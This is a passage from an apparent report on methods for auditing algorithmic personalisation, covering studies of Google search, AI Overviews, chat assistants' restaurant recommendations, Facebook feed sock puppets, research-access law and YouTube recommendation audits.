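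Among the searches for politicians, location had more effect on common names such as "Bill Johnson" and "Tim Ryan", probably because Google couldn't tell which person the user meant. Google also uses recent searches to resolve ambiguity. Danny Sullivan, who spoke for Google's search team, said in posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable that a series of related searches might help Google understand that a user means an animal rather than a car. An audit of search history should therefore test words with several meanings shortly after related searches.

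The wording of a query can also affect results, even when the topic stays the same. Kliman-Silver and colleagues included both "Is Global Warming Real" and "Man Made Global Warming Hoax". If sceptics tend to type the second and other people the first, the two groups may see different pages without any personalisation. Audits that use the same queries for every account deliberately exclude this effect. That is right for measuring how the engine treats users, but it misses differences in what people read that come from their own choice of words. Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* describes a *Nature* study of real users, which found that Google's results for Democrats and Republicans differed little in ideology and that what people chose to engage with mattered more.

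Using realistic queries also limits the conclusion. Popular searches affect many people, but Hannák and colleagues didn't test whether Google treats rare ones differently, and their list was entirely in English and mostly about American interests. An auditor would learn little about users' experience from a query that nobody types, however strongly the engine personalised it.

Noise also depends on the query. Kliman-Silver and colleagues found that two simultaneous searches for "school" from the same place often returned substantially different pages, while results for brand names such as "Starbucks" varied less. About a quarter of the noise for local terms came from map results, usually because one page had a map and the other didn't. The 2012 audit had found much less noise on Google, so an auditor can't safely reuse a baseline from an earlier study or from another type of query.

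### Accounts with months of history

*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2021) gave its synthetic users a much longer and more realistic history. The researchers ran 150 of them in 25 US cities from 22 October 2020 to 8 February 2021. In each city, two behaved like Democrats, two like Republicans and two like people with no party preference.

The users were not logged in, but each had a distinctive combination of browser, screen and other device settings that websites could use to recognise it. They connected through home internet addresses because traffic from these is harder to identify as automated than traffic from data centres. The partisan users each visited three to five of their ten assigned partisan sites a day, and made three to nine partisan searches. All 150 users then searched for the same election terms, which the researchers took from Google's lists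 of trending searches and updated as events unfolded.

The average Jaccard index between two users was 0.58, or roughly six shared websites out of eight. That number combines the effects of noise, location and history, so it doesn't measure personalisation alone. The more informative result is that websites a user had visited often were more likely to appear on that user's first page. Users in Democratic cities also got more liberal results than users in Republican cities, mainly because Google showed local news sites.

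The users' politics made no detectable difference to the ideology of their results. Past visits did affect the results, but the sites that gained were mostly popular and fairly centrist. Strongly partisan sites were so unlikely to reach the first page that the small boost from past visits didn't get them there.

The later audit found a clear effect of browsing history where the earlier one found none. Google may have changed its system in the eight years between them. The later audit also used longer browsing histories and ran during an election, when many websites were competing to appear for the same searches. It is hard to say which difference mattered most, but the earlier result doesn't justify a general claim that Google ignores browsing history.

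The election study also found that past visits had an even stronger effect in Google's "Top stories" box than in the ordinary results, although Google had said in 2018 posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable that the box was never personalised. Google could have changed the box after 2018, but an auditor who assumed the statement still held would have had no reason to check it for personalisation.

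### DuckDuckGo's study and the missing baseline

Google made those statements in reply to DuckDuckGo. In *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*, DuckDuckGo (2018) reported that most people who searched Google for the same term at the same time got a results page that nobody else saw. DuckDuckGo competes with Google partly by promising not to personalise, so it had an interest in this finding.

DuckDuckGo recruited volunteers on Twitter, who sent in screenshots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). At 9 pm Eastern time on 24 June 2018, 87 people searched for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations", first logged out in a private browser window and then in a normal one. DuckDuckGo compared the order of the websites and of the news and video boxes. Of the 76 people on desktop computers, 57% saw a unique results page in private mode for "immigration", 68% for "gun control" and 92% for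 "vaccinations".

Nobody ran the same search twice from identically configured browsers, so the study has no noise baseline. Without one, a results page could easily be unique by chance. Suppose Google made seven random yes-or-no choices on each page, such as whether to swap two neighbouring links, regardless of who was searching. That would produce 2⁷ = 128 equally likely pages. The chance that none of the other 75 people got the same page as a given person would be (127/128)⁷⁵, or about 56%. With ten such choices, it would be 93%. Random variation could therefore produce figures like DuckDuckGo's without personalisation, though this doesn't prove that it did.

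Google could easily show most people different pages by running many tests at once. DuckDuckGo argued that if Google were only testing changes, most people would see the same page and a few would see something slightly different, but that would be true of one small test, not of many running together.

The study's better evidence comes from comparing each person's private results with their own normal results. For "gun control", these differed by an average edit distance of 1.03, while two random people's private results differed by 2.89. Pure noise should affect both comparisons about equally, so something that stayed the same for each person in both searches was influencing the results. It might have been personal history, as DuckDuckGo suspected, but it could also have been the person's location, their device or the data centre that handled their searches.

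A Google spokesperson called DuckDuckGo's study flawed because it treated every difference in results as personalisation. Search Engine Journal's *Google Refutes DuckDuckGo's Claims of Creating a "Filter Bubble"* quotes the company naming time and location as other causes. The criticism is only partly fair, because DuckDuckGo had people search at the same time and replaced all local websites with a single placeholder before comparing pages. The placeholder couldn't remove changes in the ranking of national sites, but Kliman-Silver and colleagues had found that location hardly affected results for controversial topics. They had also found little noise for these topics, which supports DuckDuckGo's case, but their findings were three years old and noise levels on Google had changed before.

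Some of the dispute is about the definition of personalisation. Google doesn't count location or language, whereas Hannák and colleagues do count location. On Google's narrower definition, the small difference between a person's normal and private results pages is roughly what the company would expect. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) made this comparison more carefully, using a browser extension that searched in a normal and a private window simultaneously. The person, place and device stayed the same, so the comparison isolated the effect of cookies. It could not measure the effect of inputs that Google receives from both windows, such as the IP address.

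### Putting a ceiling on personalisation

Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019) also used no duplicate accounts in *What did you see?*, but their conclusion depends less on having them. Before the 2017 German election, they asked the public to install a browser plug-in that searched Google at fixed times for seven parties and nine leading politicians. People installed it 4,384 times, and about 500 contributed results on an average day.

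For each search, Krafft and colleagues took the average number of links in a user's list, subtracted the average number that two users shared, and called the remainder the space for personalisation. For Alexander Gauland, a politician of the right-wing AfD, the average list had 9.1 links and two users shared 7.2, which leaves a space of about 1.8. The space was below two links for most politicians and could exceed four for parties. It was largest for the CSU, which runs candidates only in Bavaria, and it shrank when the researchers compared only users in Germany or only those in Berlin.

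Differences between two lists of search results include the effects of noise, location and everything else that varies, as well as personalisation. DuckDuckGo needed to separate these causes because it claimed that personalisation was large. Krafft and colleagues did not need to, because they claimed that it was small. If all the causes together change fewer than two links, personalisation alone can hardly change more. Without a baseline, their estimate of personalisation is too high, but this error does not undermine their claim.

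The upper limit is an average and applies only to these searches. A few people with very unusual results would barely change the average, and the search terms were names of parties and politicians, which are rarely ambiguous. The donors were volunteers, many of them probably readers of *Spiegel Online*, which promoted the project. The researchers also left out the news stories at the top of the page, where the 2020 election study later found its strongest effect.

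Here, too, the choice of measure matters, as the results look more personalised when compared rank by rank than when compared by the order of shared links. Two users' results for a party differed about 11% of the time in first place and 89% of the time in tenth. But the links that users shared tended to appear in the same order, so Kendall's tau was mostly above 0.7 for parties.

The plug-in's automatic searches visibly raised the interest recorded in Google's own statistics for two of the less famous politicians, Dietmar Bartsch and Katrin Göring-Eckardt. Krafft and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have affected the results, since the plug-in never clicked on a link, but they couldn't check.

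### Audits of AI-written answers

Since then, Google has added AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that appear above the links. Auditors in 2025 and 2026 have had to measure the summaries' text and the sources they cite. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 29.8% of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. An audit of the links therefore can't replace an audit of the summary.

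When Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran identical queries twice for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, they also found that the sources behind AI Overviews changed more than Google's ordinary results did. They then made cosmetic edits to each query without changing its meaning, and compared the sources using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a list and equals 1 for identical lists. The overlap was 0.49 between the original and edited queries, 29% lower than between two runs of the same query. An auditor who changes a user's persona and the phrasing together could easily mistake the effect of the phrasing for personalisation.

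*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) collected results for 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. The code of some pages contained a complete AI Overview that Google had hidden from users, so software that only searched the code would have counted answers nobody could see. The researchers found no significant differences between five locations, but they searched without logging in, so the audit doesn't test whether an account's history changes the advice a parent gets.

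Chat assistants are difficult to audit in another way, because they give their recommendations in prose. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity where to eat and drink in two areas of Bali. The 96 queries described eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker looking for a quiet café, with six phrasings for each kind in each area. Repeating them over a week produced 2,208 answers. Pitenin compared these with a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars there and found that the assistants never recommended 85.6% of them.

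Identical queries to the same assistant gave quite different lists, with the average Jaccard index ranging from 0.22 for Claude to 0.45 for Gemini. Rephrasing lowered the overlap further, from 0.40 to 0.19 for Perplexity. When Pitenin repeated some of the queries two weeks later, the answers differed about as much as they had within the first week, so most of the variation came from randomness in the answers rather than changes in the systems. Asking an assistant a single question is therefore a very poor test of whether it recommends a particular café.

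The audit's most useful lesson is that errors in an auditor's own software can produce a statistically significant result. Pitenin tested whether assistants favour venues listed on Foursquare, an open database of places, by comparing the odds of a recommendation for listed and unlisted venues. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The preliminary analysis gave 1.70, a statistically significant advantage for listed venues. After Pitenin corrected errors in the program that matched names in the answers to venues on the list, the ratio fell to 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.13. Since the interval includes 1, the corrected audit detected no effect in either direction.

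The matching errors did this because they were more common for venues that were not on Foursquare. In an invented example, assistants recommend listed and unlisted venues equally often, in 100 of 1,000 opportunities each. If the program recognises 95 of the recommendations for listed venues but only 60 of those for unlisted ones, the odds ratio is (95/905) ÷ (60/940), or about 1.6, entirely because of the program's errors.

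The statistical tests did not reveal a second error. Pitenin had added 70 venues to the list after looking up names that the assistants had mentioned, and that lookup hadn't collected opening hours. Missing hours were therefore partly a sign that an assistant had already recommended the place, which made venues with listed hours seem less likely to be recommended.

Pitenin's employer, Norly, sells tools that help restaurants become more visible to AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, much as DuckDuckGo did. Pitenin disclosed this, published the analysis plan before the main data collection and reported results that don't help the company's case, including the one on Foursquare. The queries went through the assistants' APIs rather than their consumer apps, and each question included a description of the customer. The audit therefore can't show what an assistant would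 recommend when it can draw on a user's earlier conversations.

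## Facebook's news feed: identical accounts that were shown different posts

An auditor studying a Facebook feed has no query to hold fixed. Facebook picks posts from whatever the account follows, and which posts it picks depends on the account. Krafft and colleagues, whose *Why do we need to be bots?* is the source of the five steps described earlier, faced this difficulty when they investigated a complaint about local television news.

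Rhein-Neckar Fernsehen (RNF), a private regional broadcaster in Germany, heard from Facebook followers who were unhappy with the news they saw. Some felt they got only "Blood & Crime" stories, although RNF also posted weather forecasts, council news and much else. German broadcasting rules include a principle of neutrality, and it is unclear how a station can follow that principle on Facebook if an undisclosed algorithm decides which posts each follower sees.

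The researchers wanted to know whether followers saw only part of RNF's news, and how the selection changed over time. A new follower might start with a fair sample and happen to click on a few crime stories. Facebook would then show them more crime stories, and they would click again, until crime stories had replaced the rest.

### Why the researchers needed fake accounts

RNF gave the researchers full access to its Facebook account, but Facebook showed page owners only highly aggregated figures, so the researchers could not tell from them whether a particular post had reached a particular follower.

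Facebook had no API (an interface through which software can request data) that provided the data needed to answer the question. It sometimes granted researchers extended access but never replied to the team's request. A scraping audit would not have worked either, because a personalised feed exists only for an account.

Facebook offered no way for RNF's real followers to share only RNF's posts with the researchers. Collecting data from the followers' accounts would also have captured their friends' posts. The researchers rejected this on privacy grounds, which left sock puppets as the remaining option.

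### Thirty accounts in ten days

For a preliminary study, Krafft and colleagues created 30 accounts by hand, using email addresses from various providers. Each account followed only RNF. Every day, the researchers' software logged in to each account, scrolled through its feed and saved the posts.

The accounts received different selections of posts from the first day. Over the next few days, no two feeds showed the same posts in the same order. After three days, no two feeds contained the same selection of posts, even in a different order.

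On the fourth day Facebook started banning the accounts, several a day, because the researchers could not supply telephone numbers to verify them. After ten days none remained. The team had too little data for further analysis, so it could not give RNF's followers an answer about the crime stories.

### What the early differences show

The experiment had 30 duplicate accounts and no treatment account, so it could measure only the noise baseline. That baseline still partly answers the first question. If the feeds contained only RNF's posts and the software scrolled to the end of each one, at most one of the 30 feeds was complete, since two complete feeds would have matched. In that case, Facebook left out some of RNF's news for at least 29 of the accounts.

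This doesn't show that Facebook favoured crime stories, because the researchers don't report whether crime stories made up a larger share of each feed than of everything RNF had posted.

They also don't report how much the feeds overlapped, and feeds that are all different can still share most of their posts. Suppose RNF published 20 posts and Facebook left three out of each feed at random. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three, so the chance that no two of the 30 feeds match is about 68%. But two feeds would still share an average of between 14 and 15 of their 17 posts.

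The cause of the differences is also unclear. The accounts had email addresses from different providers and may have differed in other ways the researchers didn't think to control, such as the exact time of each login. Facebook may have put them in different A/B tests, or its selection of posts may be partly random. Carry-over could then have enlarged a small initial difference.

Loading each feed twice in quick succession would have helped to separate these explanations. If an account's two feeds resembled each other more than they resembled other accounts' feeds, some lasting property of the account would be affecting which posts it was shown. Otherwise, chance would be the better explanation. The test would be imperfect because Facebook might hold back posts that the account had just seen. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) goes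 further and calls it impossible to run exactly the same experiment on a recommender twice.

With 30 accounts that all disappeared within ten days, the researchers had no opportunity to test which property mattered.

### Suspicion as an undisclosed input

One possible explanation is that Facebook suspected some accounts more strongly than others of being bots. It banned the first accounts on the fourth day and may have suspected them earlier. If that suspicion affected the feeds, as in the earlier example with suspected bots, accounts that looked identical to the researchers could have received different posts. The data neither support this explanation nor rule it out.

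A platform could deliberately treat auditors differently from other users. Krafft and colleagues compare this to Dieselgate, the scandal over diesel cars that detected when they were on a test stand and ran differently there than on the road. They raise it as an objection to their own proposal that platforms should let accredited scientists run bots. The platform would not ban these bots, but it would know which accounts they were. The proposal therefore requires the platform to treat them like human users, which an outsider would find hard to check.

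Different treatment can also be unintentional. A platform might limit what unverified accounts can see to hinder spammers, without considering the effect on researchers. Or a ranking system trained on real people's clicks might predict poorly for an account that never clicks. The audit is misleading in either case, although intent matters when deciding whether to blame the platform.

An auditor could check the sock puppets by recruiting a few people who were new to Facebook, asking them to follow only RNF, and comparing their feeds over the first few days with those of the puppets. People with years of activity on Facebook would be less informative because their feeds would differ anyway. If the newcomers' feeds differed from the puppets' by more than the puppets' feeds differed from one another, the auditor would have reason to distrust the puppets, though the difference might still come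 from how the newcomers behaved.

### How bans bias a comparison

Platforms are unlikely to ban accounts at random, and non-random bans can create a false effect even in an audit that assigned its accounts randomly. Random bans would only reduce the audit's sample size.

Suppose an auditor runs 40 accounts, half with a declared age of 20 and half with a declared age of 50. Half the accounts in each age group have a trait that the auditor doesn't know about. Political posts make up 30% of the feed for accounts with the trait and 10% for the others. Age has no effect on these shares, so both age groups average 20%.

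Now the platform, which checks young users' accounts more strictly, bans eight of the ten younger accounts that have the trait. That leaves the younger group with ten accounts at 10% and two at 30%, an average of 13.3%, while the older group still averages 20%. An auditor who compares the remaining accounts will report that the share of political posts is almost seven percentage points lower for younger users.

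Auditors can reduce this risk by reporting how many accounts each group lost and when, and by repeating the analysis on data from before the first ban. In the RNF experiment, only three days of data came before the first ban, which is probably too little to study how a user's clicks change a feed. A later replication on TikTok also lost accounts to bans.

### Why platforms remove fake accounts

Facebook has good reasons for banning accounts like these. Quartz's *Bots aren't spreading fake news on Facebook; humans are* describes a paper by Facebook's security staff about accounts that represent no real person and exist to amplify false news. Facebook said it had acted against 30,000 fake accounts in France before the country's presidential election. Krafft and colleagues accept that detecting bots is fundamental to a trustworthy social network.

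The RNF accounts only read posts, so they could hardly have misled anyone. However, a manipulator's account may also look harmless until its owner starts using it, and a platform cannot rely on a stranger's claim that an account is for research. Accounts that record feeds can also collect other people's personal information. Krafft and colleagues mention Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data, but they do so to argue for more scrutiny of political advertising.

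These reasons justify removing unidentified fake accounts, but not leaving researchers without an alternative. Krafft and colleagues also ask for better data for page owners and a way for users to share selected parts of their feeds. Researchers could have used either to answer the question about RNF without fake accounts.

### A data donation project on Instagram

In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a German watchdog group, released a browser add-on to study Instagram. It copied posts from volunteers' feeds and sent them to a database. About 1,500 people installed it. From their data, the group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing particular kinds of bodies, and that politicians were likely to reach more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied both findings.

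In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on broke its terms of service, which forbid automated data collection. It also argued that the project violated EU privacy law, because volunteers' feeds contained posts by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted those people's data as soon as they reached its server and that its published code showed this. The data did leave the volunteers' browsers before it was deleted, so Facebook's objection had some basis, but it seems a weak reason to end the project rather than change the add-on.

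According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook warned that it would have to "move to more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue and ended the project on 13 July 2021 because it felt it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them," and the company said it had looked for ways to continue the project without violating privacy.

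A few weeks later, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers whose own add-on collected political and other ads. Facebook cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission called that claim "inaccurate" and urged Facebook to make exceptions for researchers acting in good faith.

### Breaking the terms of service in the US

American auditors used to worry about prison as well as lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access, and prosecutors could argue that anyone who breaks a website's terms does so. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, who had helped to set out the five audit designs, challenged the law in court with three other researchers and a journalism organisation. Two of the researchers, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to test whether race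 or gender affected how recruitment sites ranked candidates, by creating fictitious job seekers and vacancies. They would label both as fictitious so that real users would not waste time on them.

In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that researchers' plan to create test accounts in breach of websites' terms of service was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge reasoned that people seldom read terms of service, which are long and often change, so the terms give poor warning of what is criminal. Treating a breach as a crime would also let private companies write criminal law, "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". On the court's reading, a user breaks this law by getting around a barrier such as a password check, which researchers don't do when they log in to test accounts with passwords they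 created.

The decision left several risks. A company can still sue for breach of contract. The court didn't decide whether researchers who continue after receiving a cease-and-desist letter lose their authorisation. ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* also points out that the decision was only one judge's opinion and that no order stopped the government from prosecuting. The ACLU of DC, which represented the researchers, appealed, but dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, which the group regards as confirming the victory.

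Since then the main disputes have been over contracts. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped public posts for research on hate speech, and claimed that the research had cost it millions of dollars. X lost in the trial court in March 2024. Rub's *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* describes that ruling as one of three within a few months in which a Californian federal court rejected a platform's contract claims over scraping. X appealed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* records that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to decide. These cases are about scraping, and an auditor who accepts a platform's terms when opening 30 false accounts could be in a weaker position.

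A recent ruling may help projects that rely on volunteers. Amazon wanted to stop an AI agent made by Perplexity from visiting its site for customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary ban on the agent in August 2026 because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. By the same reasoning, a group that supplies a browser add-on might not be the one accessing Facebook. That would not help researchers running sock puppets, because they are themselves the users. The ruling also concerns only Amazon's chances of winning, and the case continues.

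### The position in the EU

European researchers gained some protection in December 2025, when the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because its terms prohibited independent collection of public data. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that the Commission found that such a ban directly contradicts the law when applied to eligible researchers. A later section covers who is eligible and what data the law entitles them to. In July 2026 X committed to removing the ban for these researchers, and the Commission gave it six months to carry out the plan (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

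This protection may not last. X has asked an EU court to annul the decision, arguing among other things that the Commission read the researchers' rights too broadly (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026). The undertaking is also narrow, since X has agreed only to stop forbidding scraping in its terms (Bekavac and Palmieri, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026). X has not promised to refrain from blocking researchers by technical means, and a promise about scraping public data does not clearly cover fake accounts.

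Marsh and Seiling say that eligible researchers may scrape X without asking first. If X blocks them, they would have to contact the company, show that they are eligible and perhaps have their IP address added to an approved list. That would restore their access but also tell X which visitors were auditing it.

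## YouTube: how the choice of videos and accounts changes the result

Audits of YouTube have long produced conflicting results on whether its recommendations lead people towards extreme videos. A 2020 audit by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced recommendations from video to video and, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), charted pathways from pseudo-intellectual content to the alt-right. Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev had reported in 2019 that YouTube favoured popular videos over niche ones, which would pull viewers towards the mainstream.

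Neither audit is a reliable guide to YouTube today, because the company substantially changed its algorithm in 2019. YouTube said the change cut the time people spent watching "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that outsiders cannot recreate the old version to measure the change's effect.

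Many other audits shared the design of these two. YouTube lists recommendations beside each video, so an auditor can open a starting video (the seed), record the list, open one of the recommended videos and repeat. According to *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), both early audits did this without giving their sock puppets a watch history. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that most of the studies it covered also left out personalisation. Without a history, an audit's result depends heavily on the seed and on the rule for choosing the next video, so two teams that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

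### Testing the audit instead of the platform

In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2024), Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand ran eleven experiments, each changing one part of an audit's design, to measure how much such choices affect the results.

Every puppet first watched one of two training sets of 32 videos. One set contained fringe videos, averaging 25,000 views, from Reddit forums for flat-earthers, climate sceptics and similar groups. The other contained mainstream videos on the same topics, such as debunkings of the flat earth, and averaged 5.9 million views. The puppet then opened one of two seed videos. An earlier version of the paper, *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2023), describes these as a fringe political video about illegal immigration, with 7,100 views, and a popular video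 about Will Smith's slap at the Oscars, with 3.8 million.

YouTube listed at least 40 recommendations beside each video, so there are at least 40¹⁰, or about ten thousand trillion, possible ten-step paths from the seed video. Because of carry-over, each path needs its own puppet. The researchers used five identically trained puppets to follow five ten-step paths. One puppet always took the first recommendation, one took the last, and three followed paths in between. The five paths formed one recommendation tree, and the study collected 96 trees.

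The researchers synchronised the puppets they were comparing, so that each reached the same position in its tree within seconds of its counterpart. They also compared trees with identical configurations to measure noise. They calculated the effect of a design choice as the average difference between trees with different configurations minus the average difference between trees with the same configuration.

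| What the researchers changed | Effect on average views (millions) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, with the mainstream seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| Training set, with the fringe seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Seed, after mainstream training | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed, after fringe training | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Logged-in account or browser cookies only | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
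| Watch history cleared or kept | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
| Watching all or half of each video | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching half or a quarter | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Watching a quarter or a tenth | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |
| Clicking on a video or loading its address | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 |
| First or tenth step from the seed | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |

A negative figure means that the two configurations differed less from each other than identical ones did.

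Switching the seed changed the average views of recommended videos by 1.51 or 2.87 million, depending on the training set. Switching the training set changed them by 0.84 or 1.82 million, depending on the seed. On average, the seed, a single video, had a larger effect than the 32 training videos before it. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias.

The comparison somewhat favours the seed over the training set. The two training sets covered the same topics, but the two seeds differed in topic as well as popularity, because the researchers wanted the largest possible contrast. Two seeds on the same topic might have had a smaller effect. The researchers also used only one seed of each kind.

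The number of steps had the largest effect. Recommendations beside the seed video averaged 13.7 million views, and those at the tenth step averaged 6.0 million. The mix of channels also narrowed, from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels to about nine. Differences in the number of steps might help explain why the 2019 and 2020 audits disagreed, but Chandio and colleagues did not rerun either audit.

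Their figures also show why synchronising the puppets was worthwhile. Puppets that watched half of each video got recommendations averaging 7.8 million views in one experiment and 12.1 million in another with the same configuration. That difference is larger than the effect of changing the seed.

### Can browser cookies replace accounts?

YouTube can use browser cookies to personalise recommendations for someone who isn't logged in. This is convenient for auditors, because creating many accounts requires many phone numbers. In an early version of *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon and colleagues said they used cookies because creating a new account for each puppet was infeasible at their scale.

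Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between logged-in puppets and puppets with cookies, and concluded that cookies work as well as accounts, but the evidence is too weak to show this. They compared four trees of each kind, and the interval for the effect on views runs from about −0.9 to +1.0 million. The experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect of logging in as large as 0.84 million views, which was the effect of replacing mainstream training videos with conspiracy theories.

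The true uncertainty is probably greater because each tree appears in several comparisons, so the comparisons aren't independent. The experiment also used only the mainstream training set and the mainstream seed, so it doesn't show whether cookies and accounts carry a fringe history equally well.

To show that two methods are equivalent, an auditor has to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside that limit. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing this one to 250,000 views either way would take about 14 times as many trees, or nearly 60 of each kind.

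Hosseinmardi and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In their tests, logged-out browsing and logged-in accounts differed in how closely the recommendations resembled the watch history. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence too, but they took the difference seriously enough to create more than 150 Google accounts. An auditor who can't create that many could still give accounts to a small sample of puppets and check whether the main result changes.

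The choice might matter for a dispute about political bias. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, gave each of 360 bots its own account and phone number. Haroon and colleagues used cookies instead and found signs of a bias to the right. Chandio and colleagues note that the two audits also differed in how long the puppets watched each video and how the researchers selected the seeds, so nobody can tell which difference, if any, produced the disagreement.

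Clearing an account's watch history, by contrast, had a clear effect of 2.65 million views, so auditors can probably reuse accounts for some purposes. But Chandio and colleagues compared cleared accounts with accounts that still had their history, not with new ones. They don't claim that a cleared account is equivalent to a new one, because Google might keep data that it doesn't show the user.

Neither watching less of each video nor loading its address instead of clicking on it made a significant difference. Chandio and colleagues suggest that YouTube may count a video as watched after about 30 seconds, and a tenth of a long video lasts longer than that. If so, auditors can save a great deal of time. However, one of the watch-time intervals extends beyond three million views, and Google's own engineers have described watch time as an input to the ranking. Watch time may affect something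 other than the popularity, topics and range of channels that this study measured.

### A hundred thousand partisan puppets

Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 puppets by having each one watch 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video. To classify a video, they found Twitter users who had mentioned it and counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts those users followed. The video's slant is (R − L) / (R + L), from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For example, if the users followed 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing accounts, the slant is 0.5.

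The homepage strongly reflected this training. The first recommended video was very left-wing for 58% of the very-left puppets, and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Across the first eight recommendations, the figures fell to 33.6% and 48%.

Each puppet then opened a random training video and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendation for 20 steps. The videos hardly became more extreme. The average slant of the left-wing videos that the very-left puppets watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and the average slant of the right-wing videos that the very-right puppets watched moved from 0.77 to 0.79.

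Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. Such channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which their share declined. Yet 36.1% of the puppets came across at least one. These figures are compatible because, if the chance is 2% at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one encounter is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A headline writer could accurately use either the small or the large figure, but they would give readers very different impressions.

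Another finding depends on where the comparison starts. The very-right puppets got 37% more very right-wing recommendations at the end of the trail than at the start, which Haroon and colleagues describe as an increase with depth. But the increase was already 70% after one step, so the share fell between that step and the end of the trail.

The puppets always watched the video YouTube recommended next. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that the audit therefore shows what would happen to people who did the same.

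### The problem with clicking blindly

The way a puppet chooses videos is also an input. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) argue that unrealistic behaviour can badly distort estimates of how common a problem is. They set out to explain why puppets that followed recommendations blindly reached extreme videos, when browsing records showed that real people mostly reached such videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites.

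Their explanation relies on a simulation with 600 users and 600 items in five political topics. The far-left and far-right topics have 75 items each and appeal strongly to only a few users. The recommender suggests 20 items to a user based on what the ten most similar users have consumed, and the user picks one.

In the first simulation, new users picked items at random. Whatever they started with, they saw more and more far-left and far-right items. For users who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps.

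In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick items that they valued. Those who started in the centre rarely saw extreme items and rarely picked them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues judged whether the recommender amplified a topic by comparing what users consumed with what they would have chosen, given the same preferences, from the whole catalogue. If a user would choose 25% left-wing items from the catalogue but ends up consuming 50%, the recommender has amplified that topic. On average, the recommender reduced consumption of extreme topics, although an audit that clicked at random would have suggested the opposite.

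Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the simulation to an existence proof. Using one set of parameters, it shows that a simple recommender can produce both findings, not that YouTube works this way. Blind puppets can still show that a path to extreme videos exists, and they do behave like someone who falls asleep with autoplay on, but they can't show how many viewers take that path.

### Bots that copy real people

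Hosseinmardi and colleagues took their bots' behaviour from real users. They selected 125 sequences of 120 YouTube videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Far-right viewing dominated only about 1% of the histories they had sampled, but they took 93 of the 125 sequences from this group to measure effects on heavy viewers.

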